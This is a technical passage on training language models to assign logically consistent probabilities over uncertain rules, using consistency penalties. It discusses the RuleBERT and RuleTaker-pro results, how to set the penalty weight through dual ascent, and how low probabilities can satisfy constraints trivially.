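Suppose a model gives 1.00 to "Dave is big", 0.80 to "green" and 0.72 to "round". The first step has a violation of |0.80 − 0.90 × 1.00| = 0.10, and the second has |0.72 − 0.80 × 0.80| = 0.08. Only "green" is wrong. If both constraints have a weight of 1, raising "green" slightly lowers the total violation by 1.8 times the change, because "green" appears in both constraints. Lowering "round" reduces the total by the same amount as the change, and lowering "big" reduces it by 0.9 times the change. The penalty therefore has its largest gradient on the wrong answer, but it also moves the two correct answers unless the task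 loss holds them in place.

With several premises, the probabilities multiply. In one of the family examples, David is Ann's cousin and Mike is Ann's child. Cousins are married with probability 0.15, and a child of one spouse is also a child of the other with probability 0.90. "Mike is a child of David" should then have probability 0.15 × 1.00 × 0.90 = 0.135.

The equation is stricter than coherence. If 80 percent of green things are round and Dave is green with probability 0.90, the probability that Dave is round could be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.82, depending on how likely he is to be round if he isn't green. The constraint sets this probability to 0.72, which assumes that nothing is round unless a rule in the text makes it so. That assumption suits a puzzle whose text lists every rule, but it suits medicine much less, since a patient without the disease in question may still have a cough.

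Multiplying the premises' probabilities also treats the premises as independent, which gives the wrong answer if we add the rule that green, round things are usually nice. Dave can be round only if he is green, so he is both with probability 0.72, and the correct probability that he is nice is 0.72 × 0.90, or about 0.65. The constraint gives 0.90 × 0.72 × 0.90, or about 0.58, because it counts the uncertainty about "green" twice.

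### From stored chains to constraints

The training program builds these constraints automatically. For every fact that follows from a text, the datasets store the chain of facts and rules that leads to it, and the program turns each step of the chain into one equation. It then gets the model's probability for each fact in the equation, including intermediate facts such as "Dave is green" that aren't in the original question.

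Training begins with a warm-up on the questions alone. Each later round computes the task loss on a batch of questions and the weighted violations on a batch of constraints, then updates the parameters once for both. Each rule has its own penalty weight, which the program adjusts during training. The model receives no chains or equations at test time, so any improvement has to come from what it learned.

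### Conclusions with more than one source

Now suppose that Dave is also sad, and that sad things are seldom round. Dave can become round through "green", with probability 0.72, or through "sad", with probability 0.15. He stays not round only if both fail, so the correct answer is

$$1 - (1 - 0.72)(1 - 0.15) = 0.762$$

Nafar and colleagues get the same figure from ProbLog, the program that supplied the correct answers for one of their datasets. ProbLog assumes that its basic uncertain facts are independent, as *Weighted Rules under the Stable Model Semantics* (2026) explains, so the two chances of failure multiply.

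A constraint written for the path through "green" expects 0.72, so the correct answer has a violation of 0.042. A constraint written for the path through "sad" expects 0.15 and gives the correct answer a violation of 0.612. Applying both makes things worse. If the model has "green" and "sad" right, no answer satisfies both constraints, and their sum is lowest anywhere between 0.15 and 0.72. The penalty then favours answers below the correct one. A constraint that fits this case has to contain both paths:

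$$P(\text{round}) = 1 - (1 - 0.80\,P(\text{green}))(1 - 0.15\,P(\text{sad}))$$

Nafar and colleagues don't use constraints of this form. They define their constraint for Simple examples, in which each derived fact has a single path. In Complex examples, at least one derived fact has several paths. Complex examples make up a fifth of the data and stay in both the training and test sets.

### RuleBERT and RuleTaker-pro

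The older of the two datasets is RuleBERT, which Saeed and colleagues built from 161 DBpedia rules. A program invents facts about people and companies, a logical reasoner works out how probable various conclusions are, and templates turn everything into sentences. One part of the dataset has 70,000 examples with a depth of up to five, meaning that they need up to five rules applied in a row.

Saeed and colleagues trained without a consistency penalty. If w is the computed probability and p is the model's answer, their loss is

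$$-w \ln p - (1-w)\ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest when p equals w. They trained one model for each of 16 rules. With this loss, between 60 and 99 percent of a model's answers were within 0.10 of the computed probability. With plain true-or-false labels, the range was 22 to 49 percent.

A weakness of RuleBERT is that each rule keeps the same probability throughout. When Nafar and colleagues deleted the rules from the text, leaving only the facts, accuracy rose in most settings. For a model trained to depth 4, accuracy on one-step questions rose from 70.7 to 83.6 percent. The model had evidently learned the probabilities from the training answers and wasn't using the rules in the text.

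Nafar and colleagues made RuleTaker-pro to prevent this. It is based on RuleTaker, a collection of texts whose rules have no exceptions. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) had trained models to 99 percent accuracy on RuleTaker in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*. To each rule, Nafar and colleagues added one of eight adverbs, ranging from "never" (0) through "seldom" (0.15) and "often" (0.65) to "always" (1.00). The same rule can have "usually" in one text and "seldom" in the next, so the model has to read it. When the rules were removed from the text, the model's answers were no better than guesses. The program redraws the adverbs until about half of the correct answers are above 0.50. The largest training set has 23,805 examples, and its test set has 6,829.

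The model was RoBERTa-large with the added layers described earlier, trained for four epochs. The main measures are CA1, the percentage of answers within 0.01 of the correct probability; CA10, the percentage within 0.10; and CS1, the percentage of constraints with a violation below 0.01.

Suppose a model answers 0.85 for "green" and 0.68 for "round", where 0.90 and 0.72 are correct. Both answers count for CA10 but not CA1. The constraint between them counts for CS1, since 0.85 × 0.80 is exactly 0.68. Answers of 0.99 and 0.63 also count for CA10, since each is only 0.09 from the correct value, but they violate the constraint by 0.16, which exceeds even the 0.10 margin of CS10.

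### Accuracy and satisfaction on RuleTaker-pro

The first set of models used cross-entropy as the task loss. All of them answered test questions of depths 1 to 5, whatever depth they had trained on.

| Maximum training depth | CA1 without penalty | CA1 with penalty | CS1 without penalty | CS1 with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.2 | 38.0 | 47.8 | 44.9 |
| 2 | 38.3 | 39.5 | 35.7 | 42.6 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 41.1 | 16.2 | 34.5 |
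| 5 | 33.8 | 37.6 | 20.7 | 35.2 |

Both measures roughly doubled with the penalty at depth 3, but the model without it did unusually badly there, worse than the models trained on shallower or deeper chains. Compared with the best model without a penalty, which scored 38.3, the gain in accuracy is under three points. Nafar and colleagues give a single figure for each setting, so we can't tell whether 20.4 was a bad run.

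At depth 1, the penalty left accuracy flat and lowered constraint satisfaction by about three points, which Nafar and colleagues attribute to the small number of constraints that apply and to the model's weakness on deeper questions. One-step chains also start from facts stated in the text, which have probability 1.00. Once the model assigns a stated fact that probability, the constraint only supplies the conclusion's probability and can't train the model to multiply two probabilities below 1.00.

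Transfer to longer chains is better evidence for the method. The model trained to depth 3 with the penalty scored 33.9 on four-step chains and 33.4 on five-step chains, though neither length was in its training data. The model trained on chains of those lengths without the penalty scored 27.1 and 28.2. Training to depth 2 with the penalty also improved accuracy on longer chains, by 1.6 to 3.7 points. After training to depth 1, the penalty lowered accuracy on chains of three or more steps.

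When these models were trained with cross-entropy at full depth and without the penalty, 91 percent of their answers were on the correct side of 0.50, but only 53 percent were within 0.10 of the correct value. A model that often answered near 0 or 1 would produce this pattern. Nafar and colleagues also trained with squared error, which gave many more answers close to the correct value.

| Maximum training depth | CA10 without penalty | CA10 with penalty | CS10 without penalty | CS10 with penalty |
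|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.1 | 58.9 | 45.1 | 49.6 |
| 2 | 62.7 | 63.3 | 34.4 | 36.0 |
| 3 | 66.6 | 67.2 | 32.8 | 34.9 |
| 5 | 74.8 | 68.7 | 33.3 | 33.7 |

Without the penalty, deeper training raised accuracy (CA10) from 58.1 to 74.8 but lowered consistency (CS10) from 45.1 to 33.3. Nafar and colleagues attribute the low consistency under squared error to small errors that build up as probabilities multiply along a chain. This explains how accurate answers can break constraints, as in the example of 0.99 and 0.63, but it doesn't fully explain why consistency fell as accuracy improved.

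Adding the penalty to the most accurate of these models lowered CA10 by six points and barely improved satisfaction. Nearly all of the drop came from short chains. On one-step questions, CA10 fell from 82.8 to 70.9, while on four- and five-step questions it hardly changed. But CA1, the stricter measure, rose from 26.0 to 34.3 across all questions. The penalty thus produced more exact answers but also more that were far off. Which model is better depends on whether an error of 0.05 matters in the intended use.

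### Results on Simple and Complex questions

The CA1 scores show no sign that the penalty hurts accuracy on Complex questions, even though a single-path constraint is wrong for a conclusion with two sources. Each cell gives the score without the penalty, then the score with it.

| Task loss | Questions | Training to depth 2 | Training to depth 3 | Training to depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Simple | 39 → 41 | 20 → 40 | 34 → 37 |
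| Cross-entropy | Complex | 34 → 36 | 18 → 38 | 32 → 36 |
| Squared error | Simple | 33 → 36 | 27 → 37 | 27 → 35 |
| Squared error | Complex | 24 → 27 | 19 → 28 | 20 → 30 |

The penalty improved results on Complex questions about as much as on Simple ones. The difference between the two kinds was five, two and two points at the three depths without the penalty, and five, two and one with it. Nafar and colleagues conclude that cross-entropy with the penalty makes this difference negligible, but it was already small without the penalty. The task loss used the correct answers for both kinds, which may have kept the faulty constraints from doing much damage. An average can also hide harm to the questions where the second path matters most, since many second paths barely change the answer.

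### Results on RuleBERT and transfer between datasets

On RuleBERT, Nafar and colleagues used a more lenient measure, binary accuracy, which only requires the answer to be on the correct side of 0.50. The penalty helped most on long chains. For models trained to depths 2 to 5, accuracy on five-step questions rose by 5.6 to 9.1 points, and the best model went from 79.6 to 86.1 percent. The same models' accuracy on one-step questions changed by at most one point.

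However, binary accuracy is a weak test of long chains. Each uncertain rule makes the conclusion less probable, so after a few steps "false" is often the right label. Saeed and colleagues saw this in a model that had never trained on questions requiring a rule. Its F1 rose from 0.26 on one-step questions to 0.55 on five-step ones, because it answered "false" whenever the text didn't state the conclusion. The consistency penalty tends to lower a model's probabilities, as a later section explains, so some of the gain on long chains may come from lower probabilities rather than better reasoning.

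Nafar and colleagues also tested whether what a model learned from one dataset transferred to the other. They first trained RoBERTa on RuleTaker-pro with the penalty, then fine-tuned it on RuleBERT. A control model had the same first stage without the penalty, which separates the effect of the constraints from that of extra data. The table gives binary accuracy on RuleBERT, averaged over their results for test depths 2 to 5.

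| First stage | RuleBERT training to depth 2 | To depth 3 | To depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3 | 73.7 | 72.2 |
| RuleTaker-pro without penalty | 72.8 | 78.2 | 76.7 |
| RuleTaker-pro with penalty | 85.0 | 77.7 | 75.0 |

The penalty made a large difference in the first column, where extra data alone lowered accuracy. In the other two columns, the whole gain came from the extra data, and the model without the penalty was slightly more accurate. Individual results vary even more. After RuleBERT training to depth 3, the model first trained with the penalty scored 66.6 on five-step questions, compared with 69.6 for a model with no first stage. Consistency transferred more reliably than accuracy. Satisfaction of the constraints improved at all three depths, by about 4, 14 and 7 points, while the first stage without the penalty left it unchanged.

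Such gains may not last through further training. Saeed and colleagues trained a model on their rules and then on recognising duplicate questions. Its score on a test of symmetric relations was 0.42 after one pass through the duplicate-question data and zero after three.

### How well models handle uncertain text without this training

In early 2024, Nafar and colleagues reported that RoBERTa, even without the penalty, beat much larger models on RuleTaker-pro. On one-step questions, its CA1 was 44, compared with 41 for GPT-4 and 28 for GPT-3.5. On five-step questions, RoBERTa scored 28, GPT-4 21 and GPT-3.5 18. Adding examples to the prompt raised GPT-3.5's score on one-step questions to 41, but neither examples nor written-out reasoning helped GPT-4.

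That comparison put the GPT models at a disadvantage. RoBERTa had learned from thousands of answers that "usually" means exactly 0.90. The GPT models had to give a probability with two decimals without being told what the adverbs meant, so a sensible reading of "usually" as 0.85 would have counted as wrong. Counting answers within 0.10 as correct is fairer in this respect, and RoBERTa still led, 56 to 43 on one-step questions.

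In *QUITE*, Schrader, Lange and colleagues (2024) asked models for probabilities in realistic scenarios described in text. Systems based on formal logic did better than off-the-shelf language models. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025) found that leading models failed at basic probabilistic reasoning, though larger ones failed less.

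As of late 2026, a model's performance depends heavily on whether it reasons in writing before it answers. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) reports nearly perfect results for reasoning models on problems where everyday inference agrees with textbook logic. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), models that answered immediately didn't keep their probabilities consistent as evidence accumulated, and they didn't reliably compute answers that a simple formula gives. After enough evidence, the probability they gave the true hypothesis was on average more than 30 percentage points below the correct value.

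Words for uncertainty are a separate difficulty. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on inferences with words such as "probably", "might" and "must". Most models leaned towards "yes" or "no" regardless of the logic. So that this bias wouldn't inflate the scores, each model's score was the lower of its accuracy on questions whose answer is "yes" and its accuracy on those whose answer is "no". Only nine models beat chance on this measure. A penalty can't easily fix these errors, because the constraint needs a number for "probably", and the wrong number would train the model towards wrong answers.

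### Training on computed probabilities instead

As with the BeliefBank rules, a developer could instead use the stored chains to compute the missing answers, such as 0.90 for "green", and add them to the ordinary training questions. These answers are coherent by construction, and correct even when a conclusion has several sources, a case in which the product constraint fails. Nafar and colleagues don't compare their penalty with this alternative, so it is unclear how much of the gain requires a penalty.

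Saeed and colleagues had already shown that the alternative can work for overlapping rules. They trained one model on five rules about who is married to whom, some supporting the conclusion and others opposing it. On questions that triggered two rules, 99.3 percent of the answers were within 0.10 of the computed probability. But five rules allow only 26 combinations of two or more, and the model had 210,000 training examples.

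Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to varied situations in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They had a language model invent scenarios, such as a tournament with a few known results, and write each one as a program that computes probabilities. They then fine-tuned two open models, with seven and eight billion parameters, on the programs' outputs. The target for each question was a full distribution over the numbers from 0 to 100, which worked better than training on its mean alone. The fine-tuned models made smaller errors even on patterns of evidence that weren't in the training data.

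Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far stronger model overall, had larger errors on these questions than Llama 3 8B did before fine-tuning. These errors may not reflect bad reasoning, because Zhang and colleagues treat the program's output as the truth, and each program needs assumptions about details the scenario leaves open, such as how much an athlete's form varies from match to match. A model with different but reasonable assumptions would count as wrong. The fine-tuned models had a chance to learn the programs' usual assumptions.

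Models may even learn more from computed probabilities than from the true outcomes. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied models that recommend one of three flights to a user in each of five rounds, and then see which one the user prefers. The best possible assistant starts out unsure of the user's tastes and updates its beliefs by the rules of probability after each choice. A model trained on that assistant's recommendations agreed with it in 84 percent of cases, compared with 69 percent for a model trained on the flights that users really wanted.

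Some of that difference comes from the measure itself, since the first model was trained to imitate the assistant. But its mistakes were also more sensible. When it chose wrongly, it gave the assistant's second choice an average probability of 52 percent and the last choice 17 percent, compared with 48 and 26 percent for the other model. In early rounds, the flight a user really wanted can depend on tastes the user hasn't yet revealed, so a model trained on that flight learns to make confident predictions without the evidence for them.

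A penalty is still useful where nobody can compute the correct probabilities. In RuleTaker-pro, every chain starts from facts that the text states as certain, so the rules determine all the later probabilities. A doctor's question often doesn't start from such facts. The developer may know how often flu causes a fever but not how likely this patient is to have flu. No program can then compute the correct probability that the patient has flu or a fever, but a constraint can still relate the model's two answers. The experiments on RuleTaker-pro and RuleBERT do not test cases like this.

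## Setting the strength of the penalty during training

The penalty weight λ sets how much breaking a rule counts relative to error on the task. With λ at 0.5, a change that lowers the violation by 0.10 reduces the total loss as long as it raises the task loss by less than 0.05. A developer can fix λ in advance, keep it at zero during the first part of training, or let the training program adjust it separately for each rule. The choice matters most when the model has trouble learning the conclusion of a rule, because a strong penalty can then worsen a correct prediction for the premise.

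### How a strong penalty spoils a correct answer

In the earlier example about the rabbit, the premise is certain and the rule has probability 0.85. Suppose the model is stuck at 0.50 for the conclusion, perhaps because it can't find the relevant rule in a long text. The training data include the answer for the premise, whose probability p should be 1.00. With squared error as the task loss, training minimizes

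$$(p-1)^2 + \lambda\,|0.50 - 0.85p|$$

As long as 0.85p is above 0.50, the slope of this loss is 2(p − 1) + 0.85λ. The slope is zero at p = 1 − 0.425λ, so increasing λ lowers the premise's probability.

| λ | Probability of the premise | Violation | Task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 0.97 or more | 0.588 | 0 | 0.17 |

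When λ reaches about 0.97, p falls to 0.50/0.85, or 0.588, and stays there as λ increases further. The constraint now holds exactly, but only because p has moved away from a correct answer. Squaring the violation would weaken this effect, leaving p at 0.83 instead of 0.588 when λ is 1. However, with the squared penalty the constraint would never hold exactly.

If instead nothing holds the conclusion at 0.50, any positive λ leads to the correct probabilities, 1.00 for the premise and 0.85 for the conclusion. Real models probably fall between these two cases. Suppose moving the conclusion away from 0.50 adds as much to the training loss as moving the premise the same distance from 1.00. The constraint then holds once λ reaches about 0.41, with the premise at 0.83 and the conclusion at 0.70. The penalty has moved the conclusion 0.20 closer to its correct value and the premise 0.17 further from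 its own. A good value of λ therefore depends on how easily the model can learn the conclusion, which nobody knows before training.

### Fixed weights and the warm-up

The simplest method is to choose one λ and keep it fixed throughout training. A value that works in one project may not work in another, because its effect depends on the scale of the penalty and of the other terms in the loss. Cross-entropy can be several times larger than squared error on the same answers, and if the program sums the violations in a batch instead of averaging them, doubling the number of constraints doubles the penalty.

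Training on the task loss alone at first (a warm-up) makes it safer to add a penalty later. At the start, the model's answers to premises are little better than guesses, and a penalty would pull the conclusions towards those guesses. After a warm-up, more of the premises are right, and the task loss counteracts changes to those answers. Li and colleagues completed the ordinary fine-tuning first, then fine-tuned the model again with the penalties, at no more than a third of the original learning rate (which controls the size of each parameter update). They describe this order as critical when labels are scarce.

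### Adjusting λ by dual ascent

Pres and colleagues distinguish the weighted penalty, a "soft constraint", from a hard constraint, which allows only models that satisfy the rules exactly. Lagrangian methods try to enforce the hard constraint by changing λ during training. In a procedure called dual ascent, they update the model's parameters to lower the total loss and update λ to raise it. Because the loss contains λ times the violation, its slope with respect to λ is the violation, so the weight on a rule grows as long as the model keeps breaking it.

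Nandwani, Pathak and colleagues (2019), in *A Primal-Dual Formulation for Deep Learning with Constraints*, applied it to neural networks that label words and sentences. Each rule has its own λ, which all examples of the rule share. Their training loop has four steps:

1. Set every λ to zero and train on the task loss for a fixed number of steps.
2. Measure each rule's violation on a small batch of examples, multiply it by the weight step size α, and add the result to that rule's λ.
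3. Hold the weights still and update the model on the task loss plus the weighted violations.
4. Increase the number of model updates for the next round, reduce α, and go back to step 2.

If the number of model updates per round starts at one and grows by one each round, 100 changes to λ come with 5,050 model updates. The model therefore has more and more updates in which to adapt to the current λ before it changes again. The proof that the procedure converges to a local solution depends on this increase.

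In one test, Nandwani and colleagues assigned types to entities mentioned in text, with constraints such as "nothing is both a library and a camera". With 5 percent of the training data, the method cut the number of violations from 22,715 to 25. It also raised mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that is high when the correct types rank above the wrong ones, from 68.6 to 80.1. A constant λ did about as well at its best value, but finding that value took a long search, and the results varied significantly with λ. The main benefit of adjusting λ in this experiment was therefore a shorter search. The constant λ worked best when set to the average of the values that dual ascent had reached.

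Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, make a stronger case for dual ascent. They trained a classifier to give one class an average probability of at least 70 percent, and tried the same 20 numbers as fixed weights and as values of α. No fixed weight came within a percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50 and 54 percent, and the six largest pushed it to 75 percent or more. With dual ascent, 15 of the 20 values of α hit the target, and the other five were too small for λ to grow in time. Accuracy at the target was 84 percent, compared with 74 percent for the fixed weight that came closest. Dual ascent added about 5 percent to the training time.

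They concede that a finer search might have found a suitable fixed weight between 1 and 2.15. But in some problems no such weight exists. In one of their examples, every weight below 1 fails to meet the requirement, and every weight above 1 overshoots it and makes the result on the main objective much worse.

This argument applies less well to consistency training. Ramirez and colleagues recommend hard constraints for non-negotiable requirements and fixed penalties for preferences. A developer who trains for consistency usually wants correct answers, and in the rabbit example, meeting the constraint exactly gave the worst answer in the table.

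### What the printed algorithm does to λ

Nafar and colleagues based their training loop on that of Nandwani and colleagues but changed the timing of the updates. For each constraint in a batch, the program adds λ times the violation l to the penalty, then immediately updates that rule's λ. It reduces α at the end of the round. The λ values can change in every round after the warm-up, whereas in the original method they change less and less often.

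There is a discrepancy in how Nafar and colleagues describe the change to λ. Their text refers to the rules with the highest accumulated λ, which implies

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \alpha\, l$$

The pseudocode in their appendix instead has

$$\lambda \leftarrow \alpha\, l$$

which discards the old weight. Suppose α is 0.1 and a rule has violations of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.20 in turn. Accumulation gives weights of 0.035, 0.065 and 0.085. Overwriting gives 0.035, 0.030 and 0.020, so the weight falls as the model improves.

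The two versions can produce very different models. Because a violation is at most 1, overwriting never lets λ exceed α. If the violation changes slowly, overwriting is like adding α/2 times the squared violation to the loss. In the rabbit example with α at 0.1, overwriting would leave the premise's probability at 0.99, while accumulation would eventually lower it to 0.588.

Accumulation seems the more likely reading, with "λ +" missing from the printed line, though only the training code could settle the question. Accumulation matches the text and the method that Nafar and colleagues say they followed, and it fits the size of the effect better. For the deepest RuleBERT training data, they set α to 0.001, so overwriting would have kept every weight at or below 0.001. A penalty that weak would be unlikely to have a large effect, but over six epochs, the share of constraints on intermediate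 facts that held to within 0.25 stayed above 90 percent with the penalty and below 60 percent without it.

### Why accumulated weights cannot fall

The violation in this method is an absolute difference, so it is never negative, and adding a positive multiple of it to λ can never lower λ. A rule that the model broke often in the first epoch keeps the weight it gained then, even if the model has satisfied the rule ever since. λ also never falls in the method of Nandwani and colleagues, who count a satisfied constraint as zero, by however wide a margin the model satisfies it. They do this so that when they sum over all the examples of a rule, the satisfied ones don't cancel out the broken ones.

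Nafar and colleagues interpret a rule's final λ as a sign of how prone the rule is to violation. It is only a rough sign, because common rules receive more updates than rare ones, and violations early in training, when α is larger, affect λ more.

Reducing α over time slows the growth of λ but does not lower it. In the rabbit example, if the model adapts fully after each update, λ gets halfway to 0.97 after about 19 updates with α constant at 0.1, and after about 190 with α constant at 0.01. A smaller α therefore delays the loss of the correct answer but does not prevent it. Nandwani and colleagues divide the initial α by 1 + βt, where t is the number of updates and β is a constant. Under this schedule, a violation that never shrinks would still raise λ without limit, but more and more slowly. In a short training run, λ may in practice stop at a moderate value.

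The update that Ramirez and colleagues describe includes a tolerance ε, which allows λ to fall:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(\text{violation} - \varepsilon)\bigr)$$

With ε at 0.05, a rule's weight falls if its violation is 0.02 and rises if its violation is 0.20. This helps with rules that the model has learned. In the rabbit example, where the conclusion can't move, λ would still climb to 0.83 and push the premise down to 0.65. An upper limit on λ protects the premise better in that case. A limit of 0.25 would keep it at 0.89.

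Ramirez and colleagues also point out that a λ that never stops growing often means that the model cannot satisfy the constraint. But λ can also stop growing because the model has satisfied the constraint with a wrong answer, as in the rabbit example.

### Accuracy over six epochs

Nafar and colleagues normally trained for four epochs but extended one comparison to six. The table gives binary accuracy on RuleBERT at depth 3 on development data, which is set aside for choosing settings.

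| | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 | Epoch 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 49.00 | 70.00 | 77.95 | 75.85 | 70.93 | 72.62 |
| α = 0.1 | 49.00 | 79.15 | 78.42 | 76.90 | 77.00 | 64.51 |
| α = 0.01 | 49.00 | 79.32 | 80.87 | 79.32 | 78.17 | 78.57 |
| α = 0.001 | 49.00 | 70.90 | 78.55 | 80.85 | 78.55 | 78.75 |

The best setting depends on when training stops. After two epochs, the models with the two larger values of α were about nine points ahead of the model without a penalty, while setting α to 0.001 had made almost no difference. After three epochs, 0.01 was the best setting, and after four, 0.001 was. By the sixth epoch, the model with α at 0.1 had fallen nearly 15 points from its peak and was eight points behind the model without a penalty. A developer who compared only the final models would have concluded that this penalty was harmful, although it looked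 clearly successful after two epochs.

Each figure comes from a single run, so the variation between runs is unknown. The model without a penalty lost almost five points between epochs 4 and 5, more than the three-point gap between its peak and the highest peak with a penalty. Comparing peaks also favours the penalty, because its best score is the highest of 18 figures and the baseline's is the highest of six. The difference between 80.87 and 80.85 is meaningless. It is more convincing that all three penalized models beat the baseline in every epoch from the second to the fifth, but these are successive measurements of the same four runs, so they count for much less than twelve independent comparisons would. The table supports the claim that a larger α acts sooner, but it can't show that 0.01 is better than 0.001.

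Nafar and colleagues don't explain the late fall at α = 0.1. The rabbit example suggests that the accumulated weights may have become large enough to override correct answers. *Sufficiently Accurate Model Learning for Planning* (2021) describes a similar effect in another field. On one of its training curves, the weight on a constraint grows while the constraint is unmet, which can raise the ordinary loss until the constraint holds again. But the model without a penalty also lost seven points after its peak, so the cause could instead be overfitting (learning the training examples too closely) or an unlucky run. Recording the task loss on the training data would help to separate these explanations, because overfitting normally lowers that loss and an excessive penalty should raise it.

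### Results for different weights in other experiments

The suitable weight can vary enormously even within one project. In 2019, Li and colleagues trained with three kinds of constraint examples: labelled sentence pairs in reversed order, 100,000 unlabelled pairs and 100,000 unlabelled triples. They chose these weights by accuracy on development data alone:

| Share of labels used | Reversed labelled pairs | Unlabelled pairs | Unlabelled triples |
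|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |
| 5% | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| 20% | 1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

With fewer labels, the unlabelled examples outnumber the labelled ones by more, so they need a smaller weight. But the weight on unlabelled pairs fell by a factor of 10,000 while the number of labels fell by a factor of 100, so this imbalance doesn't fully explain the table. Larger weights made accuracy significantly worse. Li and colleagues suspect that they pushed the model towards answering "neutral" (neither sentence entails nor contradicts the other) on the unlabelled examples, and that this spread to the labelled ones.

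Even so, very small weights were enough to make the model more consistent. With 20 percent of the labels, adding the unlabelled pairs at a weight of 0.001 cut the share of pairs that broke the symmetry rule from 7.3 to 1.4 percent without lowering accuracy. These figures are averages of three runs.

*Consistency as Inductive Bias* (2026) has one of the more detailed comparisons among recent experiments. It describes a model that reasons about images and text, trained to be consistent across different views of a problem. The second row of the table gives the model's average score on ten mathematics and reasoning tests, and the last column is for training on consistency alone.

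| λ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 50.8 | 51.5 | 51.0 | 52.3 | 51.2 | 50.6 | 50.8 | 49.9 |

The average score peaks at a weight of 0.5, but one test accounts for 1.0 of the 1.6 points gained. The score on that test rose from 30 to 40. Its scores move in steps of 3.33 points, which suggests it has only 30 questions, so the gain may be just three more correct answers. On another test, every positive weight lowered the score. The averages are consistent with either a modest benefit at intermediate weights or no effect.

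Two other experiments had different results when the weight was increased. *Grounded Visual Factualization* (2025) trained a similar kind of model with a loss for factual consistency, and the model performed best at a weight of 1.0 and slightly worse on most measures at 2.0. In *CausalNTP* (2026), larger weights on a consistency term tended to reduce errors in artificial networks of causes and effects. The best weight depends on what the penalty measures, and these results don't establish a default value.

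### Choosing a weight and a stopping point

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, saved a copy of the model every 200 steps and scored each one on questions outside the training data. The score was the error rate plus two measures of incoherence, and Dragonevskiy used the copy with the lowest score as the final model. Keeping an earlier copy on this basis is called early stopping. It is a practical way to decide when to stop training, and it would have avoided the collapse at α = 0.1.

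Adding the measures together again requires deciding how much incoherence to accept for a given gain in accuracy. In two of four ordinary fine-tuning runs on a seven-billion-parameter model, the rule selected the original model because training had increased incoherence faster than it improved accuracy. A developer who cares mainly about correct answers should give accuracy priority.

The experiments suggest the following procedure:

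1. Train without the penalty several times, with different random seeds. Note how accuracy changes over time and how much the runs differ. The warm-up should last at least until accuracy is clearly above chance, which on RuleBERT took more than one epoch.
2. Average the violations over the constraints in a batch, so that λ doesn't depend on their number. Then try fixed weights a factor of ten apart, starting where the penalty is a small fraction of the task loss. With few labels, start much lower.
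3. If there are many rules of unequal difficulty, use dual ascent instead. Start every λ at zero, try values of α such as 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and set a tolerance and an upper limit for λ. The average of the final weights is also a good candidate for a fixed λ.
4. Several times per epoch, record each λ, the violations, and the accuracy on premises and conclusions separately. If the violation is falling while the premises are getting worse, the penalty is too strong.
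5. Find the saved copy with the best validation accuracy. Among the copies whose accuracy is within the normal variation between runs of that score, keep the one with the smallest violation.
6. Repeat the chosen setting and the version without a penalty with new seeds, and compare them on test data that played no part in the choice.

The penalty weight has to be tuned again when the model or the loss changes. Dragonevskiy found that settings tuned on a 1.5-billion-parameter model were unstable on the larger one, and that a weight of 1, which had ruined half the runs, worked well once the loss included an anchor term.

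## Why very low probabilities can satisfy the constraints

Even when a developer sets the penalty weight carefully, a model can meet its constraints with probabilities that carry no correct information, such as all zeros or all one half. This is called trivial satisfaction. For example, if the model gives every statement a probability of 0, no conclusion is less probable than its premise. Low probabilities are the main risk for rules with a premise and a conclusion, because several common penalties shrink as the probabilities do.

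### Right and wrong ways to satisfy one rule

In the rabbit example, the premise is certain and the rule has probability 0.85. The correct answers satisfy the rule, but so do the last two pairs in the table, which Nafar and colleagues present as a problem case and a worst case.

| | Premise | Conclusion | Violation | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before consistency training | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
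| Correct answers | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| Premise lowered | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Both at zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 |

Training that moved the model from the first row to the last would remove the violation but make the average error about five times as large.

Nafar and colleagues observed a mild form of this. With the penalty, their depth-3 model's average probability on the RuleTaker-pro test questions fell from 52 to 45 percent, even though the share of nearly exact answers doubled. They explain that lower probabilities make the constraints easier to satisfy. The correct answers average about 50 percent, so the model's average went from slightly too high to somewhat too low. Some of the decreases were probably corrections, but we can't tell from the averages which answers fell.

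### How shrinking reduces the violation

For a rule with one premise, the violation is |q − rp|, where p is the probability of the premise, q that of the conclusion and r that of the rule. Multiplying both p and q by the same factor t gives

$$|tq - r\,tp| = t\,|q - rp|$$

so the violation shrinks in proportion. Halving 1.00 and 0.50 gives 0.50 and 0.25, and the violation falls from 0.35 to 0.175, although both answers are now further from the truth. The same holds for a chain of such rules. The inconsistent answers about Dave (1.00, 0.90 and 0.36) have a total violation of 0.36. Dividing all three by ten reduces it to 0.036.

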